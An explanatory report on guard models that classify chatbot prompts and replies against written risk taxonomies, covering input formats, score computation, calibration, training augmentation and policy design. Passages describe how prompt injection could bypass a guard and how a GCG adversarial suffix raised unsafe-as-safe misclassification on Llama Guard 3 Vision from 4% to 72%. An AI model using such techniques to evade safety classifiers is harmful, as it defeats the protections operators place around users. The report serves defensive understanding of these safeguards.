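# Guard models that classify LLM prompts and responses against a written risk taxonomy: how they work, how they are scored, and whether the scores can be reproduced

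## What does a guard model do, and what is a risk taxonomy?

A guard model is a language model that classifies the inputs and outputs of another language model as safe or unsafe. The other model, which might be a shop's customer-service assistant, a tutor or a companion chatbot, talks to the user. The guard model only reads a message or an exchange and outputs a verdict, usually with the category of harm if the verdict is "unsafe". Ordinary software then acts on the verdict, for instance by blocking the message, replacing it with a stock reply or sending it to a human reviewer.

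Developers add guard models because users still get harmful text out of chatbots that have had safety training, sometimes by trickery and sometimes by accident. The guard models this report covers take their rules as written text alongside each item they classify, so the operator (whoever runs the product) can change the rules by editing a document instead of training a new model. Meta released an early model of this kind, Llama Guard, in December 2023.

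### One exchange, two checks

Suppose a person types a question into a chatbot that uses a guard model to check both inputs and outputs. The guard model classifies the question before the chatbot receives it. If the verdict is "unsafe", the exchange can end there, which saves the operator the cost of running the chatbot. If the verdict is "safe", the chatbot writes an answer, and the guard model checks it before the person sees it. Not every product runs both checks, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The output check may also delay the answer, because the software may have to hold it back while the guard model classifies it.

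It makes sense to check the prompt and the response separately because the two verdicts can differ. If someone asks how to make a bomb and the chatbot declines, the prompt is harmful but the response is not. A harmless prompt can also get a harmful response, as when someone asks how shop alarms work and the chatbot gives detailed instructions for defeating them. Checking only the prompt would let that answer through.

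The data behind *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) give a rough idea of how often safe prompts draw unsafe replies. Meta took 13,997 opening prompts from a collection that the AI company Anthropic had gathered to study harmlessness, and had one of its own models write the replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team (staff who probe models for failures) then labelled the prompts and replies separately, marking 6,769 prompts and 7,447 replies unsafe. Even if every unsafe prompt had drawn an unsafe reply, 678 unsafe replies would be left over, so at least that many answered prompts that the red team considered safe. The real number is higher, since each unsafe prompt that got a safe refusal adds one. These counts don't give a rate for ordinary traffic, because Meta chose provocative prompts and mixed the replies on purpose.

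The model card for Llama Guard 4 (2025), which appears in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, describes a tradeoff between input and output checks. An input check stops unsafe content early, while an output check gives the chatbot a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced the rate of safety violations more than output checks did, but they also raised the overall refusal rate more. For example, an input check might block an alarming message from a distressed person whom the chatbot would have pointed to a helpline.

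Prompt classification means judging what the user wrote, and response classification means judging what the chatbot answered. Inan and colleagues treat them as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and help, while chatbots mostly provide it. One guard model can do both jobs if the operator changes the wording of its instructions. For response classification, the model usually gets the prompt as well as the reply, because nobody can judge a reply like "yes, two of those should be enough" without knowing the question. For prompt classification, Meta tells developers to leave the reply out.

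### A list of harms is not yet a set of rules

A guard model classifies text using a risk taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories, usually with a short description of each. A policy combines the taxonomy with written rules for what the operator allows and forbids within each category. Inan and colleagues make the same distinction between a taxonomy, which lists the categories, and guidelines, which separate allowed from forbidden content within each one. They found no standard taxonomy to adopt, so they wrote a sample one with six categories. The table condenses the policy text in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

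| Category | Examples of what the chatbot should not do | Examples of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Help plan violence; use slurs; demean people for traits such as race, religion or disability | Discuss hate and violence, including historical events |
| Sexual content | Hold sexually explicit conversations | Give guidance on sexual health and general information |
| Criminal planning | Help with theft, kidnapping or financial crime | Explain how crimes happen, short of a usable roadmap |
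| Guns and illegal weapons | Help plan or carry out weapons crimes | Discuss the case for and against owning firearms |
| Regulated or controlled substances | Encourage or assist the use or trafficking of drugs, alcohol, tobacco or cannabis | Describe what a substance contains and what it does |
| Suicide and self-harm | Describe methods; romanticise self-harm; give a person who wants to self-harm anything except health resources | Give general information, such as statistics |

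The category name in the last row is little help in deciding whether a reply is unsafe. For example, a user might write that she has been thinking about hurting herself. The chatbot replies warmly, says it is sorry and asks what has been going on, but does not mention a helpline. Is that reply unsafe?

Meta's 2023 policy says the chatbot should offer appropriate health resources to anyone who expresses or implies a wish to self-harm. Any other response is a violation, Inan and colleagues write, "even if entirely supportive". Self-harm is the only one of the policy's six categories that lists something the chatbot should do as well as things it should not. The Llama Guard 4 card has a category with nearly the same name, but it covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. On a plain reading, a supportive reply that offers no resources does none of these. The newer category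 also covers disordered eating, which the 2023 policy does not mention.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) draws the line in yet another place. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the content of its rule base for mental-health chatbots. The first rule requires a recognised crisis resource whenever the user is in crisis or the context is self-harm, so the warm reply fails again. But the self-harm context excludes disordered eating, and a separate rule requires a referral to a licensed professional when distress is moderate or worse. The same reply can therefore pass or fail depending on the text under a shared heading. If an operator supplies only the heading, the guard model fills in the rest from its training.

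Good policies are explicit for this reason. OpenAI wrote its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) with the online-safety group ROOST, for a guard model that OpenAI released that year. The guide recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for both violating and acceptable content, and a few short examples close to the boundary between the two. It also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually".

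Researchers call a test zero-shot or few-shot depending on whether the rules come with labelled examples. In a zero-shot test, the guard model gets no labelled examples, only a taxonomy it was not trained on, given as category names with or without descriptions. In a few-shot test, the input also includes a handful of labelled examples alongside the item to be classified, but the model is not trained on them. Inan and colleagues used two to four per category, including safe ones that look unsafe. A guard model tested zero-shot may already have been trained on a different taxonomy. Meta, for example, trained Llama Guard on its own six categories before testing it zero-shot on other people's.

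### The moderation services that came first

Before guard models, a developer who wanted to screen a chatbot would normally have used a service built to moderate online comments and posts. The literature often cites three such services. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity, insults, threats and a few related qualities. The OpenAI Moderation API returns a score for each harm category on OpenAI's list. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

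Such services use a conventional classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the company builds one. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under an existing policy, and the classifier learns to distinguish the two. It "never actually sees the safety policy", so changing the policy means gathering new labels and training again.

In 2023, Inan and colleagues at Meta gave four reasons why these services were unsuitable as guards for chatbots. None of the services separated the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the AI. Each enforced a fixed policy. Customers could not fine-tune them because they were available only as hosted online services. All of them ran on small models. The researchers were arguing for Meta's own alternative, and some of their points have held up better than others since then.

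According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026 and then close, partly because demand for standalone tools like it has fallen.

OpenAI has addressed two of the objections, one of them only partly. Its moderation service no longer runs on a small model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a replacement built on GPT-4o, one of the company's large general models. The service can also return separate results for a chatbot's input and output, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation. But both results use the same categories, and the documentation warns that a refusal can still be flagged if it discusses harmful content, which is the case response classification is supposed to get right. The list of categories has grown from eleven to thirteen, but OpenAI still sets it,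 and operators cannot supply their own definitions.

Azure no longer enforces only a fixed policy, because Microsoft now lets customers add their own categories. In the standard route, described in Microsoft's *Custom categories*, the customer writes a definition, uploads at least 50 examples of the content to catch, and waits up to several hours while the service trains a new classifier. Each user can have at most three such categories, in English only. A faster route uses a language model to pick up new patterns of harmful content during an incident. Revising a custom category is still much slower than editing a paragraph in a written policy.

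OpenAI says the older method, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples, can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its own policy-reading model. It also says gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on all content. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content that needs a closer look, and a policy-reading model reviews only that content.

### Why operators want different rules

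No fixed list of what a chatbot should refuse would suit everyone, because people disagree about what belongs on it, often for good reasons. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, uses 25 categories of violation. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists among them directing users off the platform, soliciting donations and paid random items (purchases whose contents the buyer discovers only after paying). None of Llama Guard's six categories corresponds to any of these. The paper also points out that content about dating may be fine in a product for adults and wrong in one for under-18s, so even a shared category can need two policies.

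A service for teenagers needs rules that would be intrusive in most adult products. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers six ready-made policies, on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI published them partly because, it reports, even experienced teams struggle to turn a broad safety goal into precise instructions, which can leave gaps in protection or produce filters that catch far too much.

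A general-purpose taxonomy may forbid too much for a clinic. The Llama Guard 4 taxonomy that NVIDIA reproduces has a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, but a health chatbot is meant to discuss medicine. The clinicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues chose a narrower rule, under which a reply may name and explain a medication but may never give a dose or instructions for taking it.

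Operators also differ in which errors they can tolerate. Artificial Analysis suggests that clinical tools and child-safety products should favour catching more harmful messages, even if they wrongly block some harmless ones, whereas consumer chat and creative tools should favour fewer wrongful blocks, even if they miss more harmful messages.

Before relying on a guard model, an operator with its own rules needs to find out whether the model classifies well, whether it follows the rules it is given, and whether its published scores can be trusted. On classification, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, cites a 2025 test of moderation systems on young people's conversations with AI. The best system in that test missed roughly one risky interaction in three.

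The second is different from general accuracy, as an experiment by Lyu and colleagues illustrates. They gave the clinicians' rules to Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, and had it judge chatbot replies. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, it judged that 55 still needed one. When the researchers asked the same model whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55, so it could detect a resource and still misapply the rule about it.

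Artificial Analysis notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. Meta's published results for Llama Guard 4 come from an in-house test set, and the model card omits competitors' models because, according to Meta, they typically follow other policies.

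## How does a language model turn a written taxonomy into a verdict?

Llama Guard is a language model, so it takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) is. Meta turned it into a classifier by putting the rules, the conversation and a request for a verdict into one text, and training the model to continue that text with "safe" or "unsafe". No separate program checks the rules. Most later guard models work in much the same way, which makes the original version a useful example to go through step by step.

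### The four parts of the input

In Inan and colleagues' scheme, every input contains a set of guidelines, a type of classification, a conversation and an output format. The guidelines are the written policy, with numbered categories. The type of classification specifies whether the model should judge the user's messages or those of the chatbot, which Meta calls the agent. The table paraphrases and shortens an input for response classification, using the paper's example of a person who wants a tiger.

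| Part of the input | Shortened text |
|---|---|
| Type of classification | Check whether the agent's messages break the safety policy below. |
| Guidelines | O1, violence and hate: do not help anyone plan violence; discussing historical violence is fine. O3, criminal planning: do not help anyone commit crimes such as theft; explaining roughly how crimes happen is fine. (The other four categories follow the same pattern.) |
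| Conversation | The user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The agent suggests stealing one from the zoo. |
| Output format | Write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If unsafe, list the codes of the violated categories on a second line, with commas between them. |

The correct output has two lines:

```
unsafe
O3
```

If "user" replaces "agent" and the reply is left out, the correct output is the single word "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger breaks none of the six rules.

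Short lines of text mark where the categories and the conversation begin and end. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says that in Llama Guard 4 these markers are normal text, not special tokens. The rules and the conversation therefore reach the model as one stretch of text, and only training makes it treat the first as instructions and the second as material to judge. If a user types something that looks like a new rule, it reaches the model in the same form as the operator's rules. Meta's model card *Llama-Guard-3-8B* warns that such attacks, known as prompt injection, could bypass the guard model or alter its behavior.

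The format has changed little since 2023. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) kept the same four parts for a version that also accepts images, and Llama Guard 4 still takes its input in this form. However, the Llama Guard 4 template limits the assessment to the last message. The 2023 template covered the user or agent "in the above conversation", which left it unclear whether a bad message ten turns back should make the verdict unsafe.

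### From probabilities to an unsafe score

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so the first output token gives the verdict, and the probability of "unsafe" at that position can serve as a score. If "unsafe" were split into "un" and "safe", the first token could also begin "unclear" or "unlikely", and its probability would be harder to interpret.

The rest of the output requires only a few more distinct tokens. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a compressed version with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, of which moderation uses 20: the two verdict words, the pieces of the category codes, a comma, a line break and an end marker. Meta's engineers removed the connections to all the other tokens from the model's last layer. This cut the layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 and saved 131 megabytes, leaving a final model of 0.4 gigabytes.

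The model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The unsafe score comes from the probability of "unsafe" at the position where the verdict belongs.

Suppose that "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.27, with the remaining 0.13 spread over all other tokens. The raw score is 0.60. But the other tokens are not verdicts, and one can leave them out by dividing by the total for the two words that are:

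```
raw score          = 0.60
renormalised score = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.27) = 0.60 / 0.87 = 0.69
```

The logits give the same renormalised score. The two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels in their ratio, so 0.60/0.27 = 2.22 equals *e* raised to the difference between the two logits. That difference is therefore ln 2.22, or about 0.8. A softmax over those two logits alone gives 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69.

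The choice between the scores can change a verdict. With a threshold of 0.65, the item is safe by the raw score and unsafe by the renormalised one. The choice can also change how items rank. A second item with 0.64 on "unsafe" and 0.36 on "safe" has no probability left over, so both of its scores are 0.64. It ranks above the first item by the raw score and below it by the renormalised one. The 0.13 in the example is deliberately large. A guard model that has learned its output format should leave very little probability for other tokens, and then the two scores almost coincide.

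Meta's documents do not make clear which score to use. The model card for the first Llama Guard instructs users to take the probability of the first token and "turn that into" a probability for the unsafe class, but does not give the conversion. Someone could reasonably subtract the probability of "safe" from 1, which in the example gives a third answer, 0.73. In a forum reply about Llama Guard 2, a Meta employee equates the score with the probability of the "unsafe" token, which is the raw version. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) renormalises over the two label words. Such differences can affect published results as well as individual verdicts.

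Llama Guard 3 starts its output with line breaks, so its first token is not the verdict. In *Tutorial*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LuisVasquezBSC adds these line breaks to the end of the input so that the verdict is the next token. The code then takes the probability of "unsafe" over the full vocabulary, even if the model goes on to write "safe". For a harmless question about how to "kill" a Linux process, the code returns an unsafe score of about 0.00004.

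### What a score adds to the printed word

Software can ignore the score and use the word the model writes. If it always takes the most probable token, the item in the worked example comes out as "unsafe" every time. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the same item can come out as "unsafe" on one run and "safe" on the next. Comparing the score with a threshold avoids this randomness and lets the operator decide how high the score must be to block a message.

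Llama Guard 2's printed verdict can hide changes in its underlying unsafe score. In the forum thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 described a category that barred a chatbot from engaging with competitors of the bank JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asked about savings rates and then about doing the same with Goldman Sachs, and Llama Guard 2 kept returning "safe". A Meta employee replied that the original input had an unsafe score of 0.020. The score rose to 0.148 after the rule was rewritten to also bar mentioning competitors and to name a few, including Goldman Sachs. It reached 0.202 when the input also included a note that Goldman Sachs was a competitor and that the conversation therefore engaged with one.

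All three scores are well below one half, so "safe" was probably the most likely word each time, but the score rose tenfold. A threshold of 0.1 would have caught the second and third versions, and the employee suggested trying other thresholds. Whether 0.1 is sensible for that bank depends on how many innocent messages also score above it, and one conversation isn't enough to tell. The employee also cautioned that Llama Guard 2 may generalise poorly to categories so far from ordinary content moderation.

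A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the item is unsafe only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the items it scores at 0.9 are unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models on twelve public datasets. They sorted verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability of whichever verdict the model chose, so an unsafe score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe". Within each bin, they compared the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

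The original Llama Guard's calibration error averaged 28.5 percentage points on prompts and 22.7 on responses. An error above 10 usually counts as poor. It ranged from 9.0 on OpenAI's moderation dataset to 68.1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On the prompt set whose confidence distribution Liu and colleagues plotted, most of Llama Guard's verdicts had a confidence above 90%. The scores therefore work better for ranking items than as probabilities, and an operator should choose a threshold by testing it on labelled examples from the product.

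Temperature scaling, one partial remedy, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the gap of 0.8 in the worked example shrinks to 0.4 and the renormalised score falls from 0.69 to 0.60. A constant above 1 moves renormalised scores closer to 0.5 but never across it, so it cannot correct a wrong verdict at that threshold. It also leaves the order of the items unchanged. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for classifying responses than for classifying prompts.

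Because the verdict depends so heavily on one token, an attacker who has the model's weights can search directly for text that makes "safe" more probable. Chi and colleagues tried this on Llama Guard 3 Vision with 100 unsafe text-only conversations, using GCG, a method that optimises a string of characters to append to a message. In prompt classification, the share of unsafe items classified as safe rose from 4% to 72%. In response classification, it rose only from 16% to 30% when the string was in the user's prompt. It reached 75% when the string was in the chatbot's reply, but a real attacker would have to get the chatbot to write it there.

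### One run or one run per category

The same model can be used to answer three different questions about an item, depending on what the input contains and how much of the output the software uses.

A binary verdict takes one run with the whole taxonomy in the input, and the software can stop the run after the verdict token. For a multi-label verdict, which lists the categories the item violates, the software lets the same run continue to the second line, so the model generates a few more tokens. The model writes the category codes as text, without a separate unsafe score for each category. The probability of a code such as O3 can't serve as that score, because the model computes it after it has already written "unsafe" and any codes that come earlier in the list.

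Inan and colleagues score each category separately using one-versus-all classification. They run the model once per category, with only that category in the guidelines, and take the unsafe score from each run. The tiger reply should score high when the guidelines list only criminal planning and low when they list only sexual content. An operator can then set a stricter threshold for self-harm than for weapons, for example.

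Checking one category at a time takes six runs per item with Llama Guard's taxonomy and 14 with Llama Guard 3's. With the 14 categories, a product that checks both the prompt and the response would need 28 runs per exchange instead of two. The amount of text to process grows more slowly than the number of runs, because each run includes the rules for only one category. Suppose the rules for six categories take up 600 tokens, and the conversation and fixed instructions take up 200. A single run processes 800 input tokens. Six separate runs process 1,800, because they split the 600 tokens of rules between them but each repeat the other 200. As the conversation gets longer, the total gets closer to six times that of a single run.

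One-versus-all also changes what counts as a correct answer. In the run for self-harm, an item that violates only the weapons rule should be labelled "safe". Inan and colleagues count such items as negatives when they score Llama Guard on a single category. The commercial moderation services they compared it with had categories that did not match those of the test sets, so for these services they left such items out and used only harmless ones as negatives. They point out that this can raise the services' scores, because harmful items from a neighbouring category are often the hardest to tell apart from those in the target category.

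The method causes a problem when categories depend on each other. Under Meta's labelling guidelines, criminal planning applies only when an item fits no other category, so a plan for a violent attack belongs under violence and hate. In the criminal-planning run, however, the input leaves out the other categories, and the remaining rule forbids helping people with criminal activities. A model that follows this rule literally will call the attack plan unsafe, and the scoring will count that as an error.

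### Training on about 14,000 exchanges

Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for this task rather than rely on an ordinary chatbot to produce well-formed verdicts. It chose the smallest of the three sizes of its general-purpose model at the time, mainly because it would be cheaper to run. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task. Each example pairs an input in the four-part format with the correct output, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make that output more probable. For the tiger reply, this raises the probability of "unsafe" as the first token, which is later used as the unsafe score.

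The examples came from the 13,997 prompts and replies that Meta's red team had labelled, each with a category and a verdict. Inan and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of the data, about 10,500 pairs, to training and the rest to evaluation. The model card lists roughly 13,000 training examples, which is closer to the size of the whole set before the split.

Training took only 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which the paper describes as about one pass through the training data. At two examples per processor per step, that is 8,000 examples.

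Some categories had very little data. More than half of the unsafe prompts, 3,915, were about criminal planning, while only 166 were about guns and illegal weapons and 89 about suicide and self-harm. After the split, the model had roughly 67 self-harm prompts and 72 self-harm replies from which to learn the policy's requirement for health resources. Llama 2 had been trained on plenty of writing about self-harm before fine-tuning, but not on Meta's distinction between good and bad replies.

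The category counts for prompts add up to exactly 13,997, and so do those for replies, which implies that each item had only one category. The output format allows several category codes, but the training data seem to have contained few or no examples with more than one.

### Teaching the model to use the list

Training on these examples unchanged, with the same six categories in the same order in every input, would have let the model answer correctly without using the guidelines. It could have just learned which conversations Meta considers unsafe and which code goes with each. Such a model would do well on Meta's own test set but fail when an operator changed the rules.

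To prevent this, Inan and colleagues altered the training examples in two ways and also shuffled the category numbers. These changes are forms of data augmentation, which produces new examples from old ones without new labelling. The table shows each change applied to the tiger reply.

| Change to the example | Categories in the input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six, with criminal planning as O3 | "unsafe", then O3 |
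| Drop some categories that the reply does not violate | For instance criminal planning, sexual content and self-harm | "unsafe", then the code for criminal planning |
| Drop every category that the reply violates | The other five | "safe" |
| Shuffle the numbers | All six, with criminal planning as, say, O5 | "unsafe", then O5 |

Dropping categories that the item does not violate is meant to get the model used to incomplete lists, since an operator may need only two of the six categories. The tiger reply should stay unsafe whether or not the input has a rule about sexual content. But this change alone does not close the loophole, because it never alters the verdict, so a model that had memorised that advice to steal from a zoo is unsafe would still be right every time.

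Dropping the violated categories does change the verdict. With the rule against helping with crimes gone, the correct output for the same conversation becomes "safe". Training can therefore include very similar conversations with opposite answers, and the model can reliably find the correct one only by using the list. Operators depend on this behaviour when they delete a category that does not suit their product. It also prepares the model for one-versus-all classification, where each run leaves out most of the taxonomy.

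The new label "safe" is correct only if the item breaks none of the remaining rules. That is doubtful for some items, because each has only one category. For example, the red team would have put a request for help with a violent attack under violence and hate. When that category is removed, the request is labelled "safe", even though the list still contains a rule against helping people plan crimes. Such examples teach the model to ignore a rule that plainly applies. The counts don't show how many items would fit two categories, but there were probably some, since violence, weapons and criminal planning overlap.

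Shuffling the category numbers between training examples, and changing the correct output to match, trains the model to find the category in the list and copy its code onto the second line. If criminal planning were always O3, the model could learn to write O3 after any mention of theft, whatever the guidelines listed under that number. An operator whose own O3 covered gambling would then get misleading reports.

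Later developers have kept parts of this method. Chi and colleagues describe shuffling the category numbers and dropping categories that the item does not violate. They do not mention dropping the violated categories, the only change that turns an unsafe label into a safe one. *GLiGuard* (2026) applies similar changes to a guard model built on an encoder, a type of network that classifies text without generating any. Its training shuffles the order of the labels at every step and drops each candidate label with a probability of 0.15. With six labels, about 62% of examples would lose at least one. The training also removes whole classification tasks 5% of the time, so that the model learns to handle inputs that include only some of them.

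## In what ways can an operator configure today's guard models?

Depending on the model, an operator can write the rules as a numbered list of categories (as in Llama Guard), a single yes/no question, or a complete policy. Some systems search a long document for the relevant passages. The form of the rules affects what they can express and how much computation each check takes.

Suppose a games company has an assistant that helps young players find teammates and write messages to them. The company doesn't want it to help players arrange to meet offline. Four requests show what the rule has to deal with:

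- "Ask Leo if he wants to meet at the skate park on Saturday." The company wants to block this.
- "Tell Leo to meet me at the castle gate at eight." The castle is in the game, so this is fine.
- "Tell Leo I'll see him at the finals in Leeds. Dad's taking me." The company runs the finals and wants players to come.
- "Ask Leo which school he goes to." Nobody has proposed a meeting, but the company wants to block this too.

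| Design | Where the policy goes | What comes out | Is there a score? | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category list | A list in the model's template | "Safe" or "unsafe", plus categories | Yes | One short run |
| Yes/no criterion | A question or criterion next to the item | "Yes" or "no" | Yes, one per criterion | One short run per criterion |
| Full policy, written reasoning | The operator's instructions, separate from the item | Reasoning, then a label | Not by default | One long run |
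| Full policy, little or no written reasoning | A list of rules in the input | A label, often with the rule violated | In some models | One run, usually short |
| Policy lookup | A searchable set of documents | A debate, a rating and a verdict | A rating from 2 to 6 | Five runs by default |

### Editing a category list

Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 have the same 14 categories. Thirteen come from a hazard taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta adopted that taxonomy partly to encourage a common standard, and added a category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs.

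To add a rule, the games company would write another entry in the list:

```
S15: Offline Meetings.
The assistant should not help a player arrange to meet in person
someone the player knows only through the game.
```

This entry covers the skate park example, and the words "in person" should exclude the castle gate example. It does not cover the question about Leo's school, and it would probably block the message about the finals. The company could add sentences to handle these two cases, since the template is ordinary text. But Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to predict its own 14 categories, and a long entry with several exceptions is not much like any of them. The Meta employee who helped with the JP Morgan rule also warned about unusual categories in Llama Guard 2.

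Some rules also depend on facts that are not in the text. The Llama Guard 3 card warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date knowledge, and Meta recommends a more complex system for products where these matter a great deal. The finals in Leeds are a smaller example, since the model can't recognise a company event, however the rule is worded, unless the operator lists the events.

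NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 uses an even barer list. The template that Artificial Analysis reproduces gives only the names of its 23 categories, some as vague as "Needs Caution" and "Immoral/Unethical". If the company added "Offline Meetings" in the same style, the model would have to infer the whole rule from those two words. One advantage of the template is that the model gives separate verdicts on the prompt and the reply in one run, whereas Llama Guard needs two.

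Encoder models such as GLiGuard can also take a list of labels, and they respond much faster than guard models that generate text. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of encoders that process the text and the candidate labels together. For inputs of 1,024 tokens, the two Opir models that accept a list of harm categories had median delays of 13 and 26 milliseconds, compared with 72 to 309 milliseconds for five guard models that generate text. However, the larger of the two Opir models processed fewer items per second than the Nemotron model, about 51 compared with 62. The list format works well for a label such as "arranging offline meetings" but is poorly suited to expressing exceptions.

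### Asking one yes/no question

Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian judge an item against a criterion that the operator supplies with it, and answer yes or no. The company's rule might become:

```
Does the player ask for help to meet in person someone they know only
through the game, or to find out where that person lives or goes to school?
Meetings inside the game and at the company's own events do not count.
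```

This version handles all four requests, as long as the model identifies the finals as a company event. It also produces a separate score for this rule, so the operator can set a threshold for it alone.

An operator cannot use a single criterion to define how rules relate to each other. For example, a player might write that Leo has threatened her and that her mother needs the name of his school to report him. The company may want its rule on reporting threats to override its rule on personal details. If each rule is a separate question, the model answers each one without access to the other, so the company has to write the order of priority into its own software.

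The number of runs also grows with the number of rules. Artificial Analysis avoided the extra runs in its tests of Granite Guardian 4.1 by writing one broad criterion that covered violence, fraud, self-harm, privacy and several other subjects. It did much the same for ShieldGemma, although that model's advertised policies cover only four categories. A broad criterion takes one run, but the operator can't tell from a "yes" which rule the item broke.

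Mistral released a more recent model of this type, Shieldstral, on August 4, 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and accepts text and images. According to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, each input has an instruction, a question and the item to judge. The instruction sets the context and the level of strictness. The model produces one token, and the sample code renormalises the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to get a score between 0 and 1.

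An operator can make Shieldstral stricter by rewriting the instruction or by lowering the threshold. The threshold is easier to control because lowering it can only add flagged items, and on a labelled set the operator can see exactly which ones. A new instruction can raise or lower any score, so the operator has to run the whole set again.

Mistral recommends one question per policy but also allows a single broad question, such as whether the content is unsafe, with the categories listed in the instruction. The question doesn't have to be about harm. One suggested use is checking whether a chatbot refused a request, in which case a high score is not a warning. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built the model to screen its own fine-tuning data and to moderate inputs and outputs in its product Vibe.

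Mistral trained the model on policies that are easy to confuse so that it would attend to the exact question. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes how a language model rewrote safe texts so that each new version violated one policy but not a very similar one. The skate park and castle gate examples would make a good pair of this kind, because a model that had only learned to associate "meet me at" with danger would get one of them wrong.

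### Supplying a full policy and letting the model reason

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on October 29, 2025, in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator puts a policy in the system message, and the item to classify goes in the user message. The model first writes its reasoning, then gives a label in whatever format the policy specifies. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium (the default) or high.

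The model follows the approach of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, giving it policies and content to label and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts.

With the four parts that OpenAI recommends, the games company's policy might be:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Classify the player's latest request. Return only 1, 0 or R.
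1 = violates the policy. 0 = allowed. R = send to a human reviewer.
```

DEFINITIONS
Game contact: someone the player knows only through the game.
Offline meeting: being in the same physical place. Places on the
game map do not count.

VIOLATES (1)
- Proposing, accepting or planning an offline meeting with a game contact.
- Asking for a game contact's address, school or daily movements.

An operator can write a policy that lists what a guard model should allow. In one example, the allowed category (labelled 0) covers meeting inside the game, meeting at a listed company event with a parent or guardian present, and asking whether it is safe to meet a game contact. The only event listed is the Leeds finals.

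PRIORITY
The rule on addresses and schools overrides every exception.

REVIEW (R)
- It is unclear whether a place is in the game.
- The player wants the information in order to report a threat.

Return only 1, 0 or R.

EXAMPLES
"Ask Leo if he wants to meet at the skate park on Saturday." -> 1
"Tell Leo to meet me at the castle gate at eight." -> 0
"Tell Leo I'll see him at the finals in Leeds. Dad's taking me." -> 0
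"Ask Leo which school he goes to." -> 1
```

The policy can define "offline meeting" once and use the term throughout. It can also name the event, rank one rule above another and send doubtful cases to a person. But it can't supply facts about a particular player. If Leo is the player's cousin, the first example is harmless, but the company would have to add that fact to the input because neither the request nor the policy contains it.

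The draft also has a small error. The priority rule overrides "every exception", which a reader could take to include the review of threats, so the player whose mother wants to report Leo might still be blocked. Problems like this are easy to miss until someone tries the policy on real cases. OpenAI suggests running a new policy through the model before using it, to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples.

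OpenAI reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best in early tests, though the model gave reasonable results with policies of around 10,000. The draft above is shorter than 400 tokens, so it has room for a few more borderline examples. The output instruction appears twice in the draft because OpenAI recommends repeating it near the end. OpenAI also advises against a tight limit on output length, because the model needs room to reason before it gives the label.

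OpenAI recommends asking for a short rationale when accuracy matters, because it says the model then reasons more carefully. It gives no measurements to support this or the suggested length, so both are starting points for operators to test.

The output format can include a confidence field, but OpenAI's example fills it with the word "high", which is generated text and not a probability. An operator could look up the probability of the label token instead. But the model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it generates that token, so the probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1 even for a difficult case. This makes it harder to set a threshold than with a yes/no model.

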